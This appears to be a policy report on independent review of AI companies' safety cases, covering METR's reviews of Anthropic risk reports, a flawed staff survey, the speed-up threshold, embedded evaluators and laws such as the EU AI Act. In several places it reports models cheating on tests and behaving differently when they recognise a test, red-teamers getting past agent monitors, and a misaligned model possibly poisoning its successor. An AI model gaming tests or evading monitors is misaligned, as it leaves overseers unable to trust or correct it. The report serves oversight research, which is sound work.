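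The most useful finding came when METR listed the assumptions it was relying on and asked Anthropic to confirm each one. One concerned training pressure on the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. If training penalizes a model for writing certain things there, the reasoning may start to look innocent without the behaviour improving. Anthropic first answered that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

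A reviewer who had only read the report could not have found this, and Anthropic itself had not known the right answer until somebody asked. METR also wanted to check the company's answers independently by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it had completed only one interview before publishing. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist.

Anthropic fixed many of the problems over about ten weeks. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 and 9.

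In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR rated the reasoning behind each claim separately from its own agreement with the claim.

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Its training methods are relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals | Significant issues | Mostly agrees |
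| Its tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Agrees |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Limits on the model's abilities, together with safeguards, make ambitious harmful action very difficult | Significant issues | Agrees |
| Overall, the risk is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Agrees |

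The second claim provides much less reassurance if the third is false, because a test that a model can evade will find nothing whether or not there is a problem. METR was uncertain about the third claim because models may recognize tests and behave differently in them. It had also seen minor misbehaviour, some of which Anthropic's assessment had missed. In its own tests, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, but it had not checked the two models in the same way.

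The conclusion therefore depended heavily on the fourth claim, that the model was not capable enough. METR agreed with this claim too but objected to the evidence, which came mainly from a small survey of Anthropic's staff. METR admitted it would have been less confident in the overall conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

### A survey of 16 employees

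Two months later, the same survey became the main problem. A section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered the risk that AI doing research and development by itself could speed up the development of AI or weapons beyond anyone's ability to manage it. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate such work. Most of its tests for this ability had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied primarily on the survey.

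Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. It then contacted the five who had not said "unlikely" and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

One of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for counting a missing answer as a no. METR had not known about the missing answer in March, when its review said that all five had changed their answers.

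The survey's design was a more serious problem than the miscount. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". No set of answers could therefore show that the chance was very low. If all 16 employees had put it at 40 percent, Anthropic would have recorded a unanimous "unlikely". METR suggested adding an option for less than 1 percent, or letting people write any number.

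The follow-up was also one-sided. Employees who misread the question got a message only if they had answered "likely", so the corrections could only lower the apparent risk. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Employees could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, which may have influenced how they answered.

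METR's more basic objection was that AI might speed up progress dramatically even if it cannot do all of a researcher's job. For example, AI could write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people chose only the overall direction. METR was therefore uncertain whether showing that AI can't fully automate research was enough to call the risk low.

METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable of such research, and because after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a field of science.

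### Why a bad argument for a true conclusion matters

METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Readers need both findings, because the agreement alone would suggest that a survey of 16 people is good enough evidence, and the criticism alone would suggest that Opus 4.6 was dangerous.

The evidence that persuaded METR was quite good. Many people had been using Opus 4.6 for months, often for difficult technical work, and somebody would probably have noticed if it could run a research programme by itself. Such use is better evidence of what a model can do than of whether it would ever do something catastrophic, because months without an incident can't rule out rare behaviour.

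But Anthropic could not have had most of this evidence when it released the model. A safety case is meant to support a decision before anyone knows how it will turn out. If the argument is bad and the model turns out to be harmless, the developer either was lucky or had good reasons that it did not write down. METR had seen some such unpublished evidence, which made the risk look lower, but it still needed the record of public use to be confident.

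The same method would also fail for the next model, because each new model starts without a public record, and some never get one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic had an internal model, known only as Model 2, that it did not plan to release. Outsiders reviewing such a model have only the developer's argument and whatever access the developer gives them.

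METR's rating scale partly hides this problem. METR rates an issue "critical" only if it is severe enough to make METR disagree with the conclusion, and it did not use that rating in any of its first three reviews. In May it said it would likely have rated some issues critical without the outside evidence. So a developer whose argument fails can still avoid the worst rating if the conclusion is right. A separate rating for whether the argument would have justified the decision at the time would be more informative.

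METR published two versions of its May review. One assessed the original report, and the other took expected corrections into account. METR recommended reading the first, which still contains the complaint about the miscounted answer. Brookhaven had been much less open about the revision of its collider report.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's next risk report came out in August 2026 and covered its models up to 15 July. It raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the report but had not. METR still reviewed two sections of it.

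The section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) looks much more like a formal safety case than the earlier reports did. It sets out eight numbered claims, some with several supporting claims. For instance, it concludes that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". It calls this only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" in each of four supporting claims, which are based on earlier models, deliberately bad training runs, the actual training process and the alignment tests.

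Four weaker reasons can add up to a stronger conclusion, but only if each contributes something the others do not, as Calogero's example of the two balls showed. A reviewer of this section should therefore ask whether one mistake, such as missing a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test, could undermine several of the reasons at once. Anthropic lists such evaluation awareness among the section's limitations, and it was one of METR's main objections in March.

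*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes their October review of this section as relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers with a single document can check whether its reasoning is coherent, but they have little chance of finding an error like the one about training pressure, which was found only because METR had asked about something the company believed to be true.

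### Is 1.97 less than two?

METR examined the section on automated research much more closely. From 12 August to 29 October it had access to test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and Anthropic's researchers, though it did not try the unreleased models itself. By then Anthropic had a new threshold that no longer depended on full automation. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes it as two conditions: AI progress has to be at least twice as fast as the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI has to be a plausible cause of the speed-up.

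In its public report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

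The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5 percent, and nobody can measure the pace of AI research that precisely. METR's own main analysis, which used scores combining many benchmarks, found that progress had been about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was therefore a poor summary, even if the best estimate was slightly below two.

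METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepts the conclusion but questions the argument. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But a threshold gives no warning if a company treats every uncertain result as falling just short of it.

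In METR's separate assessment of the situation in October, most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. They roughly estimated that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the increase. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) was less cautious and stated the factor of two as fact in its summary.

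Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks these findings show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra's interpretation is reasonable but not certain, because METR and Anthropic's policy use different baselines. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow during METR's baseline period, a return to normal would look like a speed-up. METR also measured progress on well-specified tasks, while the policy concerns overall capabilities.

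Outsiders cannot settle the question, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, because the subject is how to speed up AI research and other developers would certainly read the details. But as Brinsa reports, METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

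## Who reviews AI developers, and do the developers act on the findings?

Nearly all outside review of frontier AI in 2026 happened because a developer agreed to it, usually on terms the developer had helped write. No law required Anthropic to show METR its private test scores, for example.

### Anthropic's rules for outside review

The most detailed terms are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months, but it has to get an outside review only when both of these conditions hold:

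- **The report covers a "highly capable" model.** Anthropic must have concluded that the model crosses its threshold for automated AI research, the doubling of progress that METR thought it might already have reached.
- **The public version is "significantly redacted".** This means that someone who reads only the public version can't meaningfully judge whether Anthropic's conclusions are right.

The chief executive, the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is the employee in charge of the policy, can each rule that a report is significantly redacted. The trust is a small group of people who own no shares in Anthropic and elect some of the company's directors. It can also request a review of any risk report, a power it gained in April 2026, according to the log of changes to the policy in Anthropic (2026).

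Requiring both conditions makes some sense, because if a company publishes its whole argument, critics can check it without being invited, as Kent did with the RHIC report. But Anthropic decides for itself whether a model has crossed the threshold. In August it judged that its models had fallen short by a gap too small for anyone to measure, which made outside review optional.

The conflict-of-interest rules are stricter than those for most panels in other fields. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and anyone above them may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and none of these people may have a relative, partner or housemate at the company. Anthropic consults its board about the choice of reviewers, and the trust must approve the choice. CERN's 2008 safety group would have failed similar conflict-of-interest rules because four of its five members worked for CERN.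 The rule on dependence is looser. It warns against reviewers who rely "entirely" on AI developers for their income and standing, so a firm that earned half its income from such companies could still qualify.

Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it. Anthropic can withhold material from them only for legal reasons, and it asks them to publish a commentary within 30 days. That is a short time for a thorough review. Barrett and his colleagues needed three months of part-time work to review DeepMind's much narrower argument, and METR had access for eleven weeks when it studied automated research at Anthropic. Reviewers can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, except for confidential details such as a model's architecture, size or cost.

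A critical review doesn't by itself stop Anthropic from going ahead. The company's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. They approve the report before it goes to the board, so they will normally have decided before the required review begins, although outsiders may have given them informal comments. Anthropic needs the board and the trust to approve a report only if its case relies heavily on the argument that other developers would create much of the risk anyway.

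Anthropic aims to have the outside review finished before the board and the trust consider the report. It also writes that third parties should eventually decide whether any developer's safety argument is adequate. For now, its system resembles the American rules on pathogen research, under which reviewers advise and the funder decides. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it followed its own procedures, which does not cover whether the results were safe.

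### Was the August 2026 report reviewed?

METR reviewed the report's sections on misalignment and automated research, although Anthropic's policy did not require this. The two reviews came out in October and November, well past the policy's 30-day target. METR lists no review of the report's assessment of chemical and biological weapons, so on the public record outsiders checked only some of the risks.

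The terms varied a good deal, even within a few weeks.

| METR's work | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section, 20 October | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Block publication or redact any part, though it did neither |
| Study of automated research, 5 November | The private report, unreleased models' test scores, training data and researchers | Redact anything that was not public, which it did to most of the evidence METR found most informative |
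| Embedded team, announced 15 October | Internal tools, offices and staff | Require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides fixed in advance |

After feedback from Anthropic, Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes to their misalignment review, mainly to wording, and kept all their conclusions. An unused veto can still influence reviewers, because they know about it while they are writing. For the study of automated research, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on them, so readers at least knew how much they were missing.

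### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside reviewer who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting such evaluators and proposed that every frontier developer do the same. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started.

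The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR will publish its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. Anthropic can still require redactions of material such as customer data, confidential legal advice and information about model architectures. METR may comment publicly on whether a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

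This access should reveal more errors like the one about training pressure. People who sit in the building, read internal discussions and watch a model during training can come across mistakes they would not have thought to ask about.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, who said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. Access to a company's secrets makes an evaluator a target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

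METR is funded by donations. It has never accepted money from Anthropic or any other AI company, and it refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. AI companies do give it a significant amount of free computing credit, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Losing the credit would set METR back, but it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably risk displeasing any one developer.

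### Accenture's two roles

Anthropic made a very different arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work.

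*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund the evaluations directly. When the company announced this, it conceded that the money ought to come from a pooled fund or from government, neither of which yet exists for the purpose. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, but the problem remains. The factories in Gujarat also paid their auditors directly, and the auditors' reports were far too favourable.

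Besides payment, Faculty is tied to Anthropic through its parent company, Accenture. In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture set up a joint business group to persuade companies to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. Stanciuc adds that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Faculty found that Claude was unsafe to deploy, it would be criticizing a product that its parent company recommends to clients.

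There are good reasons to let Accenture test safeguards. It has a reputation to protect, and it has thousands of other clients, so it does not depend on Anthropic to survive. It also knows how businesses use these models, which a small nonprofit may not. But Anthropic's policy bars any organisation with a financial interest in the company from reviewing its risk reports, and a strict reading would exclude Accenture. Anthropic has not tied the partnership to those reviews, and it acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

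### How close are the reviewers to the reviewed?

METR's critics worry more about personal ties than about money. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at a company would normally have to stay away from its audit. He also considers METR too small, and objects that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR.

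Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the terms for the embedded team. Those terms removed the veto, which answers part of the complaint. Anthropic's policy already excludes reviewers with a partner or housemate at the company, though not those with close friends there. METR's record also weakens his argument. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a no, and it suggested in public that the company had crossed its own warning threshold. A group that wanted to please its friends would have left both out. Still, social ties could affect a reviewer in ways that published disagreements wouldn't reveal, such as by making some assurances seem too obvious to check.

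His objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares its scheme to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. But a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and a regulator can act on their reports. METR can only publish its findings, and Anthropic can end its placement.

Another weakness, which no conflict-of-interest rule would catch, is that several companies and a regulator may share any blind spot METR has. METR reviews Anthropic's reports, tests OpenAI's systems and, under a small contract, advises the European Union's AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. Adding reviewers would help only if some had different backgrounds and used different methods.

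The United Nations faces a related problem with its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025. The panel has 40 members and summarizes evidence about AI, but it does not review individual companies' safety cases. Its founding resolution excludes UN employees but allows people who work for AI developers to serve if they disclose their interests. This follows the same logic as putting physicists on a collider panel, since many of the people who know most about frontier models build them. Disclosure is a reasonable rule for a large body that surveys published research, but it would be too weak for a small one that decides whether a company's new model is safe.

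### OpenAI, Google and the White House accord

OpenAI has given outsiders access for shorter periods. METR tested its GPT-5.6 Sol model before release in June 2026. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents for misaligned behaviour. They found several new ways to get past it. A METR employee had spent three weeks doing the same at Anthropic in March, and had also found ways past the monitoring.

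These exercises are the closest AI equivalent of the red team that Calogero wanted for colliders. They tested monitoring systems rather than a whole safety case, but a developer whose safety case relies on monitoring needs to know where that monitoring fails. It is not reassuring that one or two people found new weaknesses at each company in three weeks.

Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also worked with METR on trial risk assessments. Google DeepMind doesn't seem to have announced an embedded team like Anthropic's. The closest review of one of its safety cases, by Barrett and his colleagues, relied mainly on published documents.

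Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it says companies pledged to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". A company could keep this pledge with a permanent team of evaluators in its offices or with a week of outside testing. The accord's effect will depend on what access companies grant and whether evaluators can publish their findings.

### What the law requires

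The EU has the strongest legal powers over AI developers. Under its AI Act, a scientific panel of experts independent of AI providers can formally alert the European Commission if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the provider to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that these enforcement powers had just taken effect, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

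So European officials can have experts examine a model without the developer's consent, and can act on the result. None of the voluntary arrangements allows either. However, the panel cannot order anything itself, and the Commission does not have to follow up an alert. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it is unclear how far the powers extend to models that a company uses only internally. Outsiders have the least evidence of other kinds about those models.

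American requirements come from the states:

| State | In force | What large frontier developers must do | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days | Describe any use of outside assessors |
| New York (RAISE Act) | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | No audit |
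| Illinois (SB 315) | January 2027 | Similar duties | An independent audit every year from 2028 |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) lists the New York deadlines and gives the maximum penalty for a first violation as $1 million. The law's revenue threshold is $500 million a year, so that penalty is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says the Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers.

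Illinois will therefore test whether compulsory audits work for AI, but that test is more than a year away. An auditor can fairly easily check whether a developer did what it promised in its framework, but will find it much harder to establish that the framework was good enough to prevent a catastrophe.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't yet make structured, standardized claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify or refute. No settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only show that training taught the model to pass such tests. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. Her argument is a reason to expect little from the first audits, but not a reason to delay them. If auditors had to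 reject claims that rely on undefined terms, such as DeepMind's "severe harm", developers would have a reason to write better ones.

### Do developers act on the findings?

The best evidence so far comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues at the Harvard research centre published in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. Then they narrowed the contents down in stages:

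1. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.
2. Of these, 211 were adverse. Each reported test results about an identifiable model or developer and described something that could be a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.
3. Of the adverse findings, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.
4. For 154 of those 179, or 86 percent, they found no specific and proportionate response from the company on the public record.

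The researchers counted a company as having responded only if it publicly documented a particular remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly credited the outside finding. Just 25 findings drew such a response. The researchers found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

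The study's use of the developers' own frameworks is a strength because a company can't easily dismiss a finding as someone else's idea of danger if it has promised to manage that risk.

The figure of 86 percent may overstate how many warnings developers ignored. A company may fix a weakness quietly, or announce a new safeguard without crediting the people who prompted it. Companies have a good reason to keep quiet about security holes, because describing a repair can help attackers find systems that still lack it. A company may also have fixed the problem before the evaluators published, withdrawn the model, or concluded that the evaluators were wrong. If developers had silently dealt with half of the 154, they would have responded to 102 of the 179 findings, or 57 percent, without any change in the public record.

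The measure probably also misses some of the benefits of review. For instance, Anthropic's correction about training pressure made its safety argument more honest but did not add a safeguard. However, some of the 25 documented responses may not have worked, since a company can announce a remedy that fails.

None of this justifies a developer's failure to respond publicly. If it has fixed a dangerous weakness, it can usually acknowledge the finding and confirm the fix without giving details. If it thinks the evaluators were wrong, it can explain why. Either response would take very little work compared with the evaluation. Without one, the public can't tell whether a developer has fixed the problems privately or ignored the reports, and evaluators don't learn which of their findings were useful.

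The Belfer Center researchers compare this with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that AI needs similar formal procedures to give evaluators access, make companies respond and fix problems, and check that the fixes worked. METR's publications show that this can happen voluntarily. In October 2025, it published its recommendations on how OpenAI had tested the risks of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, and described what OpenAI did about them.

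## Which features would carry over to AI safety cases?

A review method from physics or biology will only help with AI if the conditions that made it work still hold. The citizen reviewers in Cambridge, for example, had more than four months to question witnesses, and the city council could turn their advice into law. Reviewers of an AI company's risk report usually don't have that much time to question witnesses, or a public body that can turn their advice into law.

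### How AI differs from the earlier fields

Nature has run no equivalent of the cosmic-ray test for AI. Collisions on the Moon vastly outnumbered those at RHIC, so physicists could argue that the risk was smaller than *N*(RHIC)/*N*(Moon). The nearest substitute for AI is the record of earlier models. Suppose people gave an old model *N*(old) tasks without a catastrophe and will give its successor *N*(new) tasks. If the successor is no more dangerous per task, the same reasoning gives:

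risk from the new model < *N*(new) / *N*(old)

AI use is growing, so this ratio will often be above 1, and a limit above 1 is uninformative. The successor will probably also be more capable, so each task may carry more risk.

In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, technology policy analyst Omaar compared fears about AI with fears about the LHC, and argued that halting physics research over the LHC fears would have been misguided. Omaar accepted that policymakers still have to deal with AI's potential risks. But the comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because CERN had evidence from nature before it switched on the LHC.

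Models also change much faster than colliders. CERN's 2008 safety report still covers the energies at which the LHC runs today. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each can describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days earlier. If reviewers then take another 30 days, some of the evidence can be up to two months old when they finish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* adds that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

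A delay at Brookhaven might have let CERN make a discovery first, but an AI company that delays could lose customers and investors, and might not make anyone safer. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) explains that Anthropic's old scaling policy tied capability levels to required safeguards and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The argument against pausing alone is reasonable, but every developer can make it, and if they all do, none will pause.

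Unlike a strangelet, an AI model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic expects models to become better at detecting and manipulating tests. It also warns that AI systems might one day do much of the research behind a risk assessment. A misaligned model could then tamper with the evidence about itself.

Finally, RHIC had a start date, so its panel could finish before anything dangerous happened. But harm from AI may build up gradually. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes how a misaligned model could do damage inside the company long before its release, for instance by trying to poison its successor. Barrett and colleagues describe another route, in which people rely too heavily on AI and let their safeguards decay, and a later model exploits the weakness.

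### Choosing reviewers and critics

Independent appointment worked in Cambridge because the city manager did not answer to Harvard and could easily find residents with no stake in the research. In Gujarat, it also required a central fund and dozens of auditing firms. AI has no such fund and few qualified reviewers, and many of the experts own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members keep shares they disclosed. In January 2026, they called for progress by the end of the year on ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they audit. Anthropic's later partnership with Accenture still relies on direct payment.

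An industry-wide body could choose the reviewers instead. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a standards body that would test models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea and wanted something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body could stop a company from picking the friendliest reviewer, but its members would share an interest in lenient rules.

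Reviewers also need the trust of people who disagree about AI. METR's critics think it is too close to Anthropic. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI risk. Adding reviewers from other backgrounds would do more to answer both complaints than adding another evaluator like METR.

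Adversarial challenge should carry over best of all the features. Brookhaven would have struggled to find a physicist who understood strange matter and wanted to stop the collider. In AI, many competent people believe the technology is dangerous, and some of them have worked for the developers.

Such critics could produce work like that of Barrett and colleagues, who wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that DeepMind's safety case fails. In one, they objected to comparing a model to a supervised employee, because a model works faster and on a larger scale, its errors are more likely to occur everywhere at once, and the people checking its work get tired or trust it too much. A counter-case is more useful than a list of imaginable disasters because it contains specific claims that the developer can answer.

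### What outsiders can check

Kent could find the mistake in the RHIC report because he knew the same physics and had nearly the same data as the panel. Outsiders can also check the logic of a published AI safety case, but much of the evidence consists of test scores and training details that only the developer has. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers at least disclose that hidden evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers.

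Anthropic also gives its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version leaves out something important. These employees know the subject well, but they have reasons to keep quiet. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that they may fear retaliation or may profit when a model is released. It cites a study in which people were willing to be dishonest as a group when they shared the reward. Employee review is therefore a useful extra check, but it does not replace review by an outsider with full access.

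### Thresholds, stages and tests

The RHIC panel had no agreed threshold for acceptable risk, so it could call almost any margin comfortable. AI developers improve on this by publishing thresholds in advance, but these only constrain a company if it can measure whether it has crossed them and can't easily change them.

Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that ruling out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for automated research was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Between late February and early July, five versions of its scaling policy took effect. One clarified the threshold for automated research, and another revised the threshold for new biological weapons. A company should correct a badly worded threshold, and Anthropic logs its changes publicly, but a verdict would be more credible if reviewers always applied the threshold that was in force when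 the company began training the model.

Staged permission worked for recombinant DNA because biologists could learn from contained experiments before trying riskier ones, and because NIH could withhold money from institutions that broke the rules. AI developers can also proceed in stages, from training to internal use, limited release and general release. They have often invited outside testers just before public release, which is too late if the worst risks arise during internal use. The first stage gate should therefore come before a company gives a new model broad access to the company's systems. Developers also need a strict gate before they let people download a model, because nobody can recall the copies.

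The polyoma experiment could test a feared hazard safely because the virus was harmless to people, and its result could be trusted in part because neither the virus nor the mice could change their behaviour in response to being tested. AI researchers can also build stand-ins, such as a simulated company in which a model has a chance to cause harm. But if the model does no harm, that is only weak evidence that it is safe, because it may have recognised the simulation and held back. Barrett and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests of a model whose workings nobody can inspect are not enough to justify deploying a highly dangerous system. Reviewers also need evidence about how the developer built the model and controls its use.

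### Laypeople and binding force

The Cambridge board heard 75 hours of testimony to judge one kind of laboratory work. No lay panel could do that for every new AI model, and few companies would show such a panel their secrets. Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of reviewer, including accountants and law firms, none of which includes ordinary citizens.

Laypeople could instead decide what counts as severe harm and how much risk is acceptable, perhaps once a year and for all developers together. They could do this without seeing trade secrets, and DeepMind has written that society should decide which harms are severe. This arrangement would also give the public a say in what reviewers look for. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies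 more than people.

The earlier reviews that had the power to enforce their decisions got it from institutions that controlled something the researchers needed. Cambridge could pass a law, NIH could withhold grants, and Britain's research councils were paying for the SPICE balloon. A large AI company doesn't depend on a research grant, so that power has to come from the law or from the company's customers and insurers. For example, Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the AI they buy and to insist that developers carry insurance for AI risks. Any binding rule has to cover every leading developer, because blocking only one company would mostly help its rivals.

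### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues have made the most detailed proposal for auditing AI companies. They want every audit report to include an "AI Assurance Level" that shows how much confidence the report deserves. The costs and dates in the table are their rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditors could still miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
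| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, testing several versions of a model from outside, with a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months, with partial access to the model's workings, full safety cases and staff interviews | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
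| 3, high | Several years, with full access to models and the right to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident records, several separate teams and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

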